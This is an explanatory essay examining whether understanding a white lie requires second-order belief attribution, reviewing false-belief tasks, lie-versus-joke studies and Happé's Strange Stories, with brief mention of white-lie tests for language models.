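# Does understanding a white lie require second-order theory of mind, and what can white-lie tests show about language models?

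## Beliefs about beliefs, lies and white lies

A white lie is a deliberate falsehood that someone tells to spare another person's feelings or to benefit that person, as when a child praises an ugly jumper that a grandparent has given them. Some psychologists and AI researchers hold that understanding a white lie requires second-order theory of mind, the ability to attribute to one person a belief about another person's mental state. Partly for that reason, psychologists have included white lies in tests such as Francesca Happé's Strange Stories (1994), and researchers have since given tests of this kind to language models.

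If understanding a white lie requires second-order theory of mind, then no one can understand the lie without second-order reasoning, though someone who reasons well about beliefs may still miss it. Even if this is true of people, it may not be true of language models, which might reach the right answer in some other way. A further question is what a test score can establish about how a model reached its answer. Much depends on what counts as "second-order", a term that authors use in more than one way.

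### One belief inside another

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires and feelings, and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone watches a woman search through her purse and assumes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. The assumption about what she thinks is a first-order belief attribution, which means it attributes to a person a belief about the world.

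Bel_X(p) means "X believes that p", where p is a statement about the world. A second-order belief attribution nests one belief inside another, so Bel_X(Bel_Y(p)) means "X believes that Y believes that p". Logicians nest their operators in the same way. For example, *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic* (Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya, 2015) uses K_a K_b for what one agent knows about another's knowledge.

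Psychologists test whether a child can attribute beliefs to others with a false-belief task, in which the right answer depends on what a character wrongly believes. In the encyclopedia's version, Jill puts a toy in a drawer and leaves. While she is away, the toy is moved to a cupboard. When Jill comes back, the experimenter asks the child where she will look for it. The right answer is the drawer. Younger children consistently say the cupboard, so they are not guessing but reporting where the toy is. The belief has to be false because if Jill were right about where the toy was, a child who ignored her beliefs would still answer correctly. Most children pass from about the age of four. Some researchers have claimed that infants already understand false beliefs, but the evidence is contradictory, and most of the field still thinks this understanding develops in the preschool years.

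### The ice-cream van

Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer devised the standard second-order test in 1985. They played a tape recording of a story while acting it out on a model town. The version below follows Hayashi's retelling in *「心の理論」の二次的信念に関わる再帰的な心的状態の理解とその機能*, a Japanese review of research on second-order beliefs.

John and Mary are in the park, where an ice-cream man has parked his van. Mary has left her money at home. The man tells her that he will be in the park all afternoon, and she goes home. Then he changes his mind and tells John that he is moving to the church. On the way he passes Mary's house. She asks where he is going, and he tells her too. John doesn't know about this conversation. Later John calls at Mary's house, and her mother says that she has just gone out to buy an ice cream. John sets off to find her. Where does John think Mary has gone?

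The right answer is the park, because John thinks Mary believes the van is there. The typical wrong answer is the church, which is also the answer every simpler way of reasoning gives, since the van is at the church and both Mary and John believe it is there. If p is "the van is in the park", then p, Bel_Mary(p) and Bel_John(p) are false, but Bel_John(Bel_Mary(p)) is true. A test can distinguish second-order reasoning from simpler reasoning only where the two give different answers, as they do here.

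In Perner and Wimmer's most favourable conditions, 66 per cent of six-year-olds answered correctly, as did 78 per cent of seven-year-olds, 88 per cent of eight-year-olds and 94 per cent of nine-year-olds. Small changes in procedure affected the results considerably. According to Hayashi, the rate rose by 19 per cent when the experimenter reminded the children, just before the question, that John did not know about Mary's talk with the ice-cream man.

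A child who says "the church" might be thinking about Mary's belief or might only be thinking about the van. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, distinguished these possibilities with a story that has a third location. Ayla moves her brother Murat's chocolate from a drawer to a toy box. Murat sees her through the window, but she does not notice. Later their mother moves the chocolate to the TV stand. Where does Ayla think Murat will look? The drawer is correct, the toy box is where Murat believes the chocolate is, and the TV stand is where it actually is. Among 72 children aged five and six, only 17 per cent of the answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65 per cent were "toy box" and 29 per cent were "TV stand". Most of the children who answered wrongly were therefore tracking Murat's belief, but not Ayla's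 belief about it. The pattern is not settled, though, since the plain-fact answer was much more common in earlier preliminary results that Arslan and colleagues cite.

Perner thought the extra layer takes years because children have to discover that mental states can contain other mental states. Kate Sullivan, Deborah Zaitchik and Helen Tager-Flusberg suspected in 1994 that the story was too hard to follow. They shortened it, cut the number of characters, and added reminders and questions along the way. They also wrote new stories around a deception. *A Second Look at Second-Order Belief Attribution in Autism* (Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan, 1994) prints one of them in full. A mother has hidden a puppy in the basement for Peter's birthday and, to keep the surprise, tells him that he is getting a toy. Peter goes down to fetch his roller skates and finds the puppy, but his mother does not see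 him. Then Grandma telephones and asks his mother what Peter thinks he is getting. A child who considers only Peter's own belief answers "a puppy", but the right answer is that his mother will say "a toy", because she doesn't know he found the puppy.

Almost half of the preschoolers, aged four to just over five, answered correctly and could justify their answer. Sullivan and her colleagues concluded that children need no new concept to move from first-order to second-order reasoning, only more capacity to hold a story in mind and process its sentences. During her call, Grandma also asks an easier question, whether Peter knows what his present is. This question tests second-order ignorance attribution (a belief about what someone else does not know), which comes up again in the studies of children's deception.

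Later results fit the idea that story load accounts for much of the difficulty. Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues (2025), in *Desires and beliefs*, gave 59 Italian children aged five to eight both the ice-cream story and one of the simplified stories, about a chocolate bar. When both answers and justifications were counted, the older children earned 46 per cent of the available points on the chocolate-bar story and 2 per cent on the ice-cream story. The second figure is far below Perner and Wimmer's, so any "usual age" has to be interpreted in light of the procedure and the scoring. Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017), in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, also link success to working memory.

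Story length may not be the whole difficulty. Huemer, Perner and Leahy (2017), in *Mental files theory of mind*, used a story no longer than Jill's. Max's marble is moved in his absence, and the experimenter asks what Max will say to the question "Do you know where the marble is?" The correct answer is that he will say yes, because he thinks he knows. Of 129 children, 70 passed at least one first-order question but failed this one both times, at a mean age of about five and a half. The 32 who passed at both levels were about half a year older on average. Both questions use the same plot, so its length cannot explain the gap. However, Max's belief is about his own knowledge, not another person's. Hayashi also thinks the lag of a year or two that remains with simpler stories is more naturally explained by children needing to acquire a concept. Five seems a realistic age for second-order success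 on an easy story and seven on a hard one, with memory and language probably accounting for much of the difference.

### Lies, deceptions and white lies

Philosophers do not agree on a definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) identifies a traditional one, under which a person lies when they make a statement they believe is false to someone else, intending that person to believe it is true. A statement can therefore be a lie even if it happens to be true, as long as the speaker believes it is false and intends the listener to believe it.

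Unlike lying, deceiving doesn't require a statement, since a packed suitcase by the door can deceive a burglar. Deception also has to succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. In a double bluff, a speaker can even deceive by telling the truth, expecting the listener to take it for a lie. For example, Pavel truthfully tells the distrustful Trofim that he is taking the train to Pinsk, expecting Trofim to conclude that he is going to Minsk.

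White lies are lies in the full traditional sense, because the speaker wants the listener to believe something the speaker thinks is false. The encyclopedia borrows an example that linguists put to people in Ecuador. Teresa tries on a new dress and asks her husband Jacobo whether it looks good on her, and Jacobo, who finds it ugly and too tight, says yes. A polite untruth is different because the speaker doesn't intend to create a false belief. For example, a servant may say "Madam is not at home" to a visitor who knows the phrase means Madam will not see him. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, since "lovely, thank you" in response to a disappointing present may be either.

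Economists sort white lies by who gains. In *White Lies*, Erat and Gneezy (2012) call a lie altruistic when it helps the other person at the liar's expense, and Pareto when it helps both. Jacobo's "yes" is a Pareto white lie if it also saves him a quarrel. In their experiments, a large share of participants were reluctant to tell even a Pareto white lie, and a smaller but not negligible share told altruistic ones that cost them a little and helped the other person a lot. The two kinds of lie differ in the motive an onlooker has to find, but not in the number of layers of belief.

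### The liar's count and the onlooker's

How many layers is that? The answer depends first of all on whose head one is counting in.

Let q be "the dress looks good". Jacobo believes that q is false and wants Teresa to believe q. For that he only has to represent Bel_Teresa(q), which is a first-order attribution. In *Thoughts about Thoughts*, Bennett makes the same point about animals that deceive, saying that wanting to produce an erroneous state of mind in another implies representing that state of mind. Bennett adds that such a deceiver always wants the victim to behave in some way, and that nobody will find evidence of an animal changing another's beliefs out of sheer goodwill. Jacobo differs from these animals because he may care only about how Teresa feels about her dress.

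A friend who overhears the exchange and understands it has to represent that Jacobo intends Teresa to believe that the dress looks good. This can be written Int_Jacobo(Bel_Teresa(q)), where Int_X means "X intends that". The friend needs one more level than Jacobo needs to tell the lie. Children and language models reading a white-lie story are always in the friend's position, so a child's ability to tell a white lie does not show that she can explain one.

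The onlooker's thought is nested, but its outer state is an intention rather than a belief. Jacobo can intend Teresa to believe him while doubting that she will, so Int_Jacobo(Bel_Teresa(q)) can be true while Bel_Jacobo(Bel_Teresa(q)) is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Don Fallis for the view that people can intend only what they expect to achieve. If that view is right, every liar does have a belief about what the hearer will believe, but it does not follow that an onlooker has to think of that belief to understand the lie.

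Psychologists have not always distinguished second-order intentions from second-order beliefs. In Susan Leekam's scheme, as Hayashi describes it, lies differ from jokes in the speaker's "second-order intention", because a liar wants the hearer to take the statement as true and a joker does not. The label is fine, but passing a test of second-order intention is different from passing the ice-cream task, which tests second-order belief.

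In a 1983 paper, the philosopher Daniel Dennett ranked minds by orders of intentionality and included the thinker's own state in the count. A creature that only has beliefs about the world is a first-order intentional system, and one that has beliefs about another's beliefs is second-order. Perner and Wimmer count only the states that the thinker attributes, so, as Hayashi points out, Dennett's number is always one higher.

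| Who is thinking, and what | Attributed state | Psychologists' order | Dennett's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child: the van is at the church | none | zero | first |
| Child: Mary thinks the van is at the church | Bel_Mary(van at church) | first | second |
| Child: John thinks Mary thinks the van is in the park | Bel_John(Bel_Mary(van in park)) | second | third |
| Jacobo: Teresa will think the dress looks good | Bel_Teresa(q) | first | second |
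| Friend: Jacobo intends Teresa to think the dress looks good | Int_Jacobo(Bel_Teresa(q)) | second, with an intention outside | third |

The claim that white lies require third-order intentionality may therefore be the same as the claim that they require second-order theory of mind.

Even under a single counting rule, the order of belief a white lie requires can depend on how a lie is defined. Bernard Williams and others hold that a liar essentially wants the hearer to believe that the *speaker* believes the statement. On that account Jacobo has to represent Bel_Teresa(Bel_Jacobo(q)), a second-order belief, and the friend has to represent a belief one order higher. The wording of the lie matters too. Unlike "It looks good on you", which is about a dress, "I love it", the stock reply to an unwanted present, is about the speaker's own mind, so a liar who wants the giver to believe it already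 has to think about one person's belief about another person's liking.

Jacobo also has a reason for lying, which is that he thinks the truth would hurt Teresa. An onlooker who understands this attributes to him a belief about Teresa's feelings. This counts as second-order theory of mind on the broad definition, but it is not a second-order belief attribution.

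## The case that white lies require second-order belief attribution

When asked about a friend's hideous new dress, people may call it nice for different reasons. Happé (1994), in *An Advanced Test of Theory of Mind*, lists four: to spare the friend's feelings, to trick the friend into going out looking awful, to be sarcastic, or to be funny. A speaker who hasn't noticed a stain on the back may also call the dress nice and simply be wrong. Because the words and the dress are the same in every case, recognising the remark as a white lie requires understanding something about the speaker's mind. Proponents of a second-order requirement try to specify what that is.

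### The argument step by step

In the earlier example, Jacobo tells Teresa that her ugly dress looks good on her. The strongest version of the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Someone who understands Jacobo's remark as a white lie can tell it apart from a mistake, a joke and a selfish lie.
2. Since the words and the dress could be the same in every case, the only way to tell them apart is by what Jacobo thinks and wants.
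3. The remark is not a mistake, because Jacobo thinks the dress looks bad.
4. It is not a joke, because Jacobo thinks Teresa does not know that the dress looks bad, and he wants her to believe that it looks good.
5. It is not a selfish lie, because Jacobo thinks the truth would hurt Teresa and he wants to spare her.
6. So someone who understands the remark as a white lie attributes to Jacobo a belief about what Teresa knows.

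Premise 3 needs only a first-order attribution. The conclusion rests mainly on premise 4, which psychologists took from research on how children distinguish lies from jokes. *Can Adolescents With Williams Syndrome Tell the Difference Between Lies and Jokes?* (Sullivan, Winner and Tager-Flusberg, 2003) explains that an ironic joker knows the listener knows the truth and so does not intend to deceive, whereas a liar believes the listener does not know it.

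Jacobo can intend Teresa to believe that the dress looks good only if he thinks that she doesn't already know otherwise, because nobody can seriously try to convince someone of something while being sure that she knows it is false. With q for "the dress looks good", this is Bel_Jacobo(not Know_Teresa(not q)), a belief about another person's mental state. Jacobo can hold this belief even if he doubts that Teresa will be convinced. This is a reply to the possible objection that an onlooker can tell that Jacobo isn't joking by recognizing only his intention that Teresa believe him, and that an intention is not a belief.

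This shows that Jacobo has the belief, but not that the onlooker has to consider it. Nobody would start baking a cake without believing that the oven works, but someone who sees a neighbour baking understands what the neighbour is doing without considering that belief. So the argument also needs premise 1. If understanding a white lie includes being able to rule out a joke, the onlooker does need to consider what Jacobo thinks Teresa knows. Premise 1 is open to doubt, because in many white-lie stories nobody would suspect a joke.

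Premise 2 is too strong for everyday speech. Happé notes that people ordinarily distinguish these motives using context, emotional expression and the relationship between speaker and hearer. A sneer, for example, can reveal sarcasm before anyone has thought about who knows what. Most tests use written stories with no tone of voice, and the premise is more plausible for those.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion requires a less advanced ability than the ice-cream task does. To think that Jacobo believes Teresa doesn't know something is to attribute second-order ignorance, which children often manage before they can attribute a second-order false belief. A child who fails the ice-cream task may therefore still meet the argument's requirement for understanding a white lie.

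### Where the second-order belief enters

The same analysis applies to other remarks. The table gives the speaker's state of mind in six cases and the deepest attribution an onlooker would need to recognise each one by its belief structure.

| Remark | What the speaker thinks is true | What the speaker thinks about the hearer | What the speaker wants the hearer to believe | Onlooker's deepest attribution |
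|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The remark | Nothing that matters here | The remark | First-order |
| Plain lie | The opposite | The hearer doesn't know the truth | The remark | Second-order |
| White lie | The opposite | The hearer doesn't know the truth and would be hurt by it | The remark | Second-order |
| Ironic remark | The opposite | The hearer knows the truth too | That the speaker doesn't mean it literally | Second-order |
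| Feigned ignorance | The speaker knows the answer | The hearer doesn't know that the speaker knows | That the speaker doesn't know | Third-order |
| Double bluff | The remark | The hearer expects a lie | The opposite | Third-order |

A liar and a mistaken speaker both want the listener to believe them. This nested intention therefore doesn't distinguish them, and an onlooker only has to notice that the mistaken speaker believes the remark. Second-order belief matters when the onlooker has to tell a lie from irony, because the liar and the ironic speaker both know their remark is false.

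The argument does not distinguish a white lie from a plain one. Both have the same structure of knowledge and deception, and differ only in the speaker's motive. An onlooker can recognise Jacobo's concern for Teresa's feelings without attributing to him a belief about a belief. The argument therefore requires second-order belief attribution for understanding the deception, but not for understanding the motive that makes the lie white.

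Feigned ignorance adds a level of mental-state attribution because the lie is about the speaker's own mind. A child who made a mess and says "I don't know who did it" wants a parent to believe that the child doesn't know. An onlooker has to represent the child's intention, the parent's belief and the child's supposed ignorance.

In Happé's double-bluff story, a captured soldier's captors want to know whether his army's tanks are by the sea or in the mountains, and they are certain that he will lie. He tells them the truth, which is that the tanks are in the mountains. Happé calls this a third-order case and summarizes it as "he knows they think he will lie". The third layer is the lie, which involves an intention to deceive.

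### Two meanings of "precondition"

The claim that understanding white lies requires second-order belief attribution can be read in two ways. On the conceptual reading, attributing a second-order belief is part of what it means to understand a white lie, just as knowing that a widow's spouse has died is part of understanding the word "widow". Whether this reading is correct depends on whether arguments like the one above succeed. On the developmental reading, children happen to need the ability to attribute second-order beliefs before they can come to understand white lies. Researchers can test this by looking for children who explain white lies well but cannot attribute second-order beliefs.

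Evidence for one reading may not support the other. If every child passed second-order tests before explaining white lies, the reason might be that explaining a white lie takes a larger vocabulary, and second-order reasoning might play no part. If some children explained white lies but failed the ice-cream task, a defender of the conceptual reading could say that they made the attribution but lost track of the task's long story, or that they didn't fully understand the lie. Either answer may be right in a particular case, but if the defender always gives one of them, no observation of children could refute the claim.

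Nakassis and Snedeker (2002) warn against confusing the two readings in the case of irony. Describing an ironic remark involves second-order mental states. They say this description is easily mistaken for a theory of how listeners understand irony, when it only supplies the logical distinctions theorists need to talk about it. They point out that adults sometimes interpret ironic remarks as quickly as literal ones, which would be surprising if each remark set off a long chain of reasoning about who knows what. Speed alone doesn't rule out such reasoning, since practised reasoning can be fast. But the warning applies equally to white lies. The table above describes how the six kinds of remark differ, and a listener might tell them apart without representing everything in it.

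A conceptual requirement would apply to anything that understands a white lie, whether a child or a language model. If the requirement is only a fact about the order in which children learn, we have no particular reason to expect it to hold for a language model, which learned from text.

### Telling lies from jokes

Most of the developmental evidence comes from work on lies and jokes. In 1991, Leekam published a chapter on the subject, and Winner and Leekam published a paper on how children distinguish irony from deception by understanding the speaker's second-order intention. In 1995, Sullivan, Winner and Hopfield studied second-order attributions in telling lies from jokes. Reviewing this work, Sullivan and colleagues report that all three found a strong association between understanding complex mental states and understanding intentional falsehoods. They add that in most such studies children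 understood the mental states about two years before they could tell lies from jokes, and they conclude that this understanding is "necessary but not sufficient".

If children have second-order belief attribution for two years and still confuse lies with jokes, it is clearly not sufficient for telling them apart. The two-year lag is weaker evidence that it is necessary, because one ability can come before another without being necessary for it, as walking usually comes before counting to twenty.

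According to Sullivan and colleagues, the 1995 study also showed that children need to grasp second-order knowledge in particular, such as "she knows that he knows", to tell lies from ironic jokes. This fits premise 4, which is about what the speaker thinks the hearer knows.

Sullivan and colleagues reused the task from that study with 39 young people, most of them adolescents. Sixteen had Williams syndrome and 11 had Prader–Willi syndrome, both rare genetic conditions, and 12 had an intellectual disability of unknown cause. In each story, a child claims to have done a chore, and an adult knows that the claim is false. For example, Frank's grandfather has seen that Frank did not clean up his dishes. Frank knows that his grandfather knows in the joke version, but not in the lie version. The experimenter read the final remark in a neutral voice and asked whether Frank was lying or just kidding.

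The grandfather knows the truth in both versions, and the only structural difference is in what Frank thinks. This design is better than varying whether the hearer knows the truth, because a child could then answer from the hearer's knowledge alone.

Still, someone could tell the lies from the jokes in these stories without second-order reasoning. The experimenter also asked "Does Frank know that his grandfather saw the dirty dishes?", which Sullivan and colleagues class as a first-order question because it concerns Frank's knowledge of an event. The right answer is no in the lie stories and yes in the joke stories, the same as for the second-order question. Someone who had learned that people don't lie when they know they have been caught could therefore classify every story correctly without thinking about what the grandfather knows.

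Few participants could tell lies from jokes. Thirty-five of the 39 correctly classified both lies, but only four correctly classified both jokes, because nearly everyone called everything a lie. When Sullivan and colleagues compared success on the two tasks, 21 people had passed the second-order knowledge questions and 17 had failed them. All four who could tell lies from jokes were among the 21 who passed.

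We would expect this pattern if second-order attribution were necessary, because nobody succeeded without it. But only four people succeeded, and if the two abilities were unrelated, all four would still fall among the 21 about 8 per cent of the time. Sullivan and colleagues also point out that far more people passed only the second-order questions than passed only the lie and joke questions. But this would happen with any two tests if one were much harder than the other.

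Studies of other groups support the same conclusion. In *Distinguishing Lies from Jokes*, Winner, Brownell and colleagues (1998) found that, among adults with right-hemisphere brain damage, the ability to distinguish lies from jokes correlated strongly with scores on tests of second-order belief. Children tend to mistake jokes for lies, but these patents made both that mistake and the reverse. Happé (1993) found that autistic people who passed only first-order tasks understood metaphor but not irony, while those who also passed second-order tasks understood both.

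An apparent exception comes from a 1995 study by Annette Karmiloff-Smith and others, in which half of the participants with Williams syndrome understood sarcastic remarks. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that those participants may have heard the remarks in a natural tone of voice and relied on that tone. If so, people can sometimes recognise sarcasm without second-order reasoning, and premise 2 fails outside carefully controlled tests.

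The lies in the chore stories are self-serving, so these results apply to white lies only by extension. *How children tell a (prosocial) lie from an (ironic) joke* (Aguert, 2023) is more directly relevant. Aguert asked seven-year-olds and adults to decide whether false remarks were prosocial lies or irony. In some cases only the speaker knew that the remark was false, and in others the hearer knew too. Both age groups used this difference to decide. This is good evidence that people use the hearer's knowledge to tell white lies from irony, but it doesn't show that they have to think about what the speaker believes the hearer knows.

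### Happé's Strange Stories

Happé was studying autism, not what white lies require. Many psychologists thought that autistic people's social difficulties came from an inability to attribute mental states, but about 20 per cent of autistic participants passed first-order false-belief tasks, and some passed second-order ones. Those who passed might have had a real theory of mind, or they might have worked out a strategy for the tasks. Happé wrote a set of more lifelike stories to see whether their success would carry over.

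There were 24 stories, two of each of 12 types: lie, white lie, joke, pretence, misunderstanding, persuasion, appearance and reality, figure of speech, sarcasm, forgetting, double bluff and contrary emotions. Each came with a picture. In one of the white-lie stories, Helen has waited all year for Christmas because she wants a rabbit from her parents. She opens a big box in front of the whole family and finds a boring old set of encyclopedias. When her parents ask how she likes her present, she says, "It's lovely, thank you. It's just what I wanted."

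Participants then answered a comprehension question, "Is it true, what Helen said?", and a justification question, "Why did she say that to her parents?" Six further stories about physical events, such as birds eating newly sown seeds, tested whether participants could follow a simple story. Nobody got more than one of the six wrong.

Happé treated the comprehension question as a check on language. If an autistic participant or a participant with an intellectual disability got it wrong, the experimenter reread the story and gave prompts until the participant understood. The story stayed in view throughout so that participants had less to remember. In the other groups, non-autistic children wrote their answers in class over several days, and non-autistic adults took the stories home overnight.

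Only answers to the justification question counted towards the score. Happé marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and as referring to a mental state or a physical one. Mental states included thoughts, feelings, desires and traits. In one story, a boy says that a friend's dog is an elephant. "He's just joking" and "the dog is big like an elephant" were both correct explanations, but only the first referred to a mental state. If someone gave more than one answer, the best one counted. A second rater, who did not know which group an answer came from, agreed with the marks in 92 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the type of story.

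Happé studied 24 autistic people and divided 18 of them into three groups of six by their performance on a separate battery of false-belief and deception tasks. One group failed all the tasks, another passed only the first-order ones, and the third consistently passed both first- and second-order tasks. The remaining six people had inconsistent results or were unavailable for later testing. The comparison groups were 13 non-autistic people with intellectual disabilities, 26 children aged six to nine, and 10 adults and older teenagers.

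| Group | People | Mean correct out of 24 | Range | People who gave at least one wrong mental-state explanation of a white lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic, failed all belief tasks | 6 | 7.5 | 6–9 | 6 |
| Autistic, passed first-order tasks only | 6 | 12.8 | 9–16 | 5 |
| Autistic, passed both orders | 6 | 20.0 | 17–21 | 1 |
| Intellectual disability, not autistic | 13 | 21.4 | 17–24 | 0 |
| Non-autistic children | 26 | 21.0 | 11–24 | 4 |
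| Non-autistic adults and older teenagers | 10 | 23.7 | 22–24 | 0 |

Almost everyone knew that the remarks were not literally true. Of the 73 participants, 63 answered all 24 comprehension questions correctly the first time, and the others missed one or two. The groups differed in their explanations. For 15 of the 24 stories, one person who had failed the belief tasks said that the character was having a joke. Another, who had passed only the first-order tasks, said that Helen was pleased with the encyclopedias "because the book was all about rabbits".

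Passing first-order tasks made almost no difference to errors on white lies, but the errors largely disappeared among people who also passed second-order tasks. This looks like strong support for a second-order requirement, but the groups were very small. Five of the six people who passed only first-order tasks made errors, compared with one of the six who also passed second-order tasks. A Fisher exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, gives about p = 0.08, just short of the usual threshold of 0.05. Happé compared the second-order group with the other two groups combined, using a chi-square test and a trend test, and found that significantly fewer of its members made errors on white lies. A Fisher test of that comparison, 11 out of 12 against one out of six, also gives a clear result, at about p = 0.004. However, the combined comparison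 doesn't isolate second-order ability, because half of the people in the weaker group had failed the first-order tasks too.

Verbal ability is another possible explanation, since the mean verbal IQ was 82 in the first-order group and 96 in the second-order group. Happé reports that this difference was not significant, but the groups were too small for that to mean much. The participants with intellectual disabilities provide better evidence that high verbal ability is not essential. Their mean verbal IQ was only 57, measured with a different test, yet they explained the stories about as well as the children did.

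However, the comparison groups cannot show whether second-order ability is necessary. The comparison children Happé recruited had all passed the second-order tasks, and so had nearly all of the people with intellectual disabilities. Testing whether an ability is necessary requires people who lack it, and the only participants known to lack second-order ability were the 12 in the two weaker autistic groups.

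Even for those 12, the error count is a coarse measure. There were two white-lie stories, and one wrong explanation was enough to count as an error, so someone who explained Helen's lie correctly but got the other story wrong would be counted the same as someone who understood neither. One person in the first-order group made no such error. That person could be a counterexample to the necessity claim, or could have given a physical explanation or none, neither of which would have counted as an error.

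Jolliffe and Baron-Cohen (1999), in *The Strange Stories Test*, repeated the experiment with 17 autistic adults, 17 adults diagnosed with Asperger syndrome and 17 non-autistic adults, using 18 of the stories. They selected only people who could pass a second-order task, and the two clinical groups still explained the stories less well, so second-order ability is not enough for understanding them. Five participants, including two of the non-autistic adults, first failed the ice-cream story but later passed a different version. Adults of normal intelligence can therefore fail that story, which makes a single failure weak evidence that someone cannot attribute second-order beliefs.

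### How the claim came to be credited to Happé

Happé never states that white lies require second-order belief attribution. She stresses that the names of the autistic groups describe how people performed on the belief tasks and are not strong claims about their underlying competence. She concludes that the stories and the belief tasks measure the same underlying ability, but this claim is about mental-state attribution in general. She lists jokes, lies and persuasion as the types of story that separated all three autistic groups, leaving out white lies, and cautions against drawing strong conclusions from such small numbers. She assigns a particular order only to the double bluff story.

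Happé also co-authored a later study that describes the test's demands more explicitly. In *Revisiting the Strange Stories*, White, Hill and colleagues (2009) write that success requires attributing desires, beliefs or intentions, and only "sometimes higher order mental states". They don't say which stories require attributing higher-order states. Earlier researchers had identified white lies as among the most demanding story types, but a story can be demanding for reasons other than the order of the mental states involved.

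*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025), a white-lie test for language models, makes a stronger claim, citing Happé for the view that correct answers to both questions "indicate second-order ToM ability". That would follow only if nobody could answer both correctly without second-order theory of mind, which is the necessity claim. Happé's results show only that, in a small group of autistic people, those who did well on second-order tasks also tended to do well on the stories.

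Some authors state outright that second-order belief attribution is necessary, as Sullivan and colleagues do for lies and ironic jokes. *The Ways We Lie*, a discussion of lying and autism for clinicians, comes closest to a general statement that includes white lies. It cites Leekam's classification and says that understanding the distinction between kinds of falsehood "requires second-order mental state understanding". It lists white lies among the falsehoods that differ from ordinary lies in what the speaker intends the listener to believe.

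Wanting the listener to believe the lie does not distinguish a white lie from a malicious one. Jacobo wants Teresa to believe that the dress looks good, but so would someone who wanted her to embarrass herself in it. *The Ways We Lie* also calls the speaker's intention a "second-order belief".

*The Ways We Lie* gives a different account of white lies in particular. Its table of developmental stages links second-order belief to the ability to keep up a lie, from about age seven, and places a sophisticated understanding of white lies at nine or later. It ties that later stage to an "interpretive" theory of mind, the understanding that two people can respond differently to the same thing and both be reasonable. With an unwanted present, a child has to see that "I like it" and "I don't like it" are equally legitimate reactions. This does not involve one person's belief about another person's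 belief, though it may well be difficult for a child to understand.

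## The case that simpler understanding is enough

A child asked why Helen praised the encyclopedias may say that she didn't want to upset her parents. That is a good explanation, and it doesn't refer to a belief about a belief. Sceptics of the second-order requirement can cite such answers to argue that a reader may understand a white lie through feelings, manners, or a first-order belief combined with a kind motive.

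### Feelings, manners and first-order beliefs

A reader who explains Helen's lie in terms of feelings thinks that she doesn't want her parents to be sad. Because this is a thought about Helen's desire about her parents' feelings, it counts as second-order theory of mind on the broad definition. But a child could have the thought without being able to represent beliefs at all.

Simpler understanding is enough to answer both of Happé's questions, whether the remark was true and why the character said it. The first is easy in Helen's story because participants are told outright that she did not want the encyclopedias. In the other white-lie story, Peter dislikes his aunt's new hat, and if a participant got stuck, the experimenter could ask what Peter thought of the hat. A participant who knows that can tell whether his remark was true. "She doesn't want to upset them" is an adequate answer to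 why Helen said what she did.

This explanation leaves out a step, since kind words presumably spare the parents only if they believe them. But a reader who gives it may simply have learned that praise pleases people and complaints hurt them. To identify such a reader, one would have to change the story. Suppose Helen's parents have overheard her complaining about the encyclopedias, and she knows it. "It's just what I wanted" can no longer fool them, and is more likely to be a joke or a peace offering. A reader who tracks only feelings would explain it the same way as before. Happé's original story can't distinguish that reader from one who has thought about who knows what.

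A reader can explain Helen's remark even more simply by knowing that it is polite to say thank you for a present and call it lovely. Such a reader can say that the remark was untrue and that she made it to be polite, without attributing any thought to her parents. Many three-year-olds have already learned to adjust their faces and words to what the occasion requires. American Scientist's *The Origins of Lying and Deception in Everyday Life* describes a child of that age, Rana, who hopes for a toy from her grandmother, unwraps a hand-knitted sweater, smiles and says "I like it."

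The remaining possibility does involve a belief. The reader thinks that Helen's parents will believe she is pleased, and that Helen is being kind. Because Helen's remark is about what she likes, her parents' belief is about her mind, but it is not a belief about a belief. In the example of the aunt's hat, the belief would be about the hat rather than anyone's mind.

| Way of understanding | What the reader thinks | Answer to "Why did she say that?" | Is there a belief about what someone knows or believes? |
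|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Helen doesn't want her parents to be sad | "She doesn't want to upset them" | No |
| Convention | People say thank you for presents | "It's polite" | No |
| Belief with a kind motive | Her parents will think she is pleased, and she is being kind | "So they'll think she likes it" | No |
| Second-order belief | Helen thinks her parents don't know she is disappointed | "She knows they can't tell she's disappointed" | Yes |

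### Which answers earn credit

Happé listed eleven examples of answers that counted as mental-state explanations. Only one of them, "He knows they won't believe him", describes what one person knows about another's beliefs, and it sounds like an answer to the double-bluff story. The list also includes "She doesn't want to upset them" and "To make them happy". Happé doesn't match the examples to particular stories, and raters judged separately whether an answer was correct, but either answer would correctly explain what Helen said.

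Answers got no extra credit for depth, so one about sadness counted as much as one about knowledge. The mental-state examples even include "It's just an expression people use", which was probably an answer to a story about a figure of speech. "Because it's polite" isn't on the list. A rater might well have accepted it as an appropriate reason for Helen's remark, but it is harder to guess whether it would count as mental or physical.

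An answer could be full of words about knowledge and still get no credit, because the raters wanted an explanation that fitted the story. One 18-year-old began 14 of his 24 explanations with "think" or "know". He explained Helen's remark by saying that she mistook the present for a rabbit and "didn't know she didn't want the book".

Someone could therefore get full marks on a white-lie story without ever considering a belief about a belief. They may also have considered one without saying so, because people rarely spell out everything they have understood. Some researchers would not require this second-order reasoning anyway. *Effect of empathic ability on white lie cognition among autism spectrum disorder* defines conceptual understanding of a white lie as accurately inferring the mental state of someone who lies to protect another person's feelings. The answer "She doesn't want to upset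 them" comes close to meeting that definition.

If an answer about feelings is enough, it is puzzling that so many of Happé's autistic participants got white lies wrong. One explanation Happé offers is that autistic people may have trouble using context to extract meaning, which she calls a deficit in "central coherence". Someone who explains a white lie as a joke may have found a reason that fits an untrue remark in isolation and missed the rest of the story. Happé thinks this deficit explains better than a theory-of-mind deficit why participants gave the wrong mental state instead of none at all.

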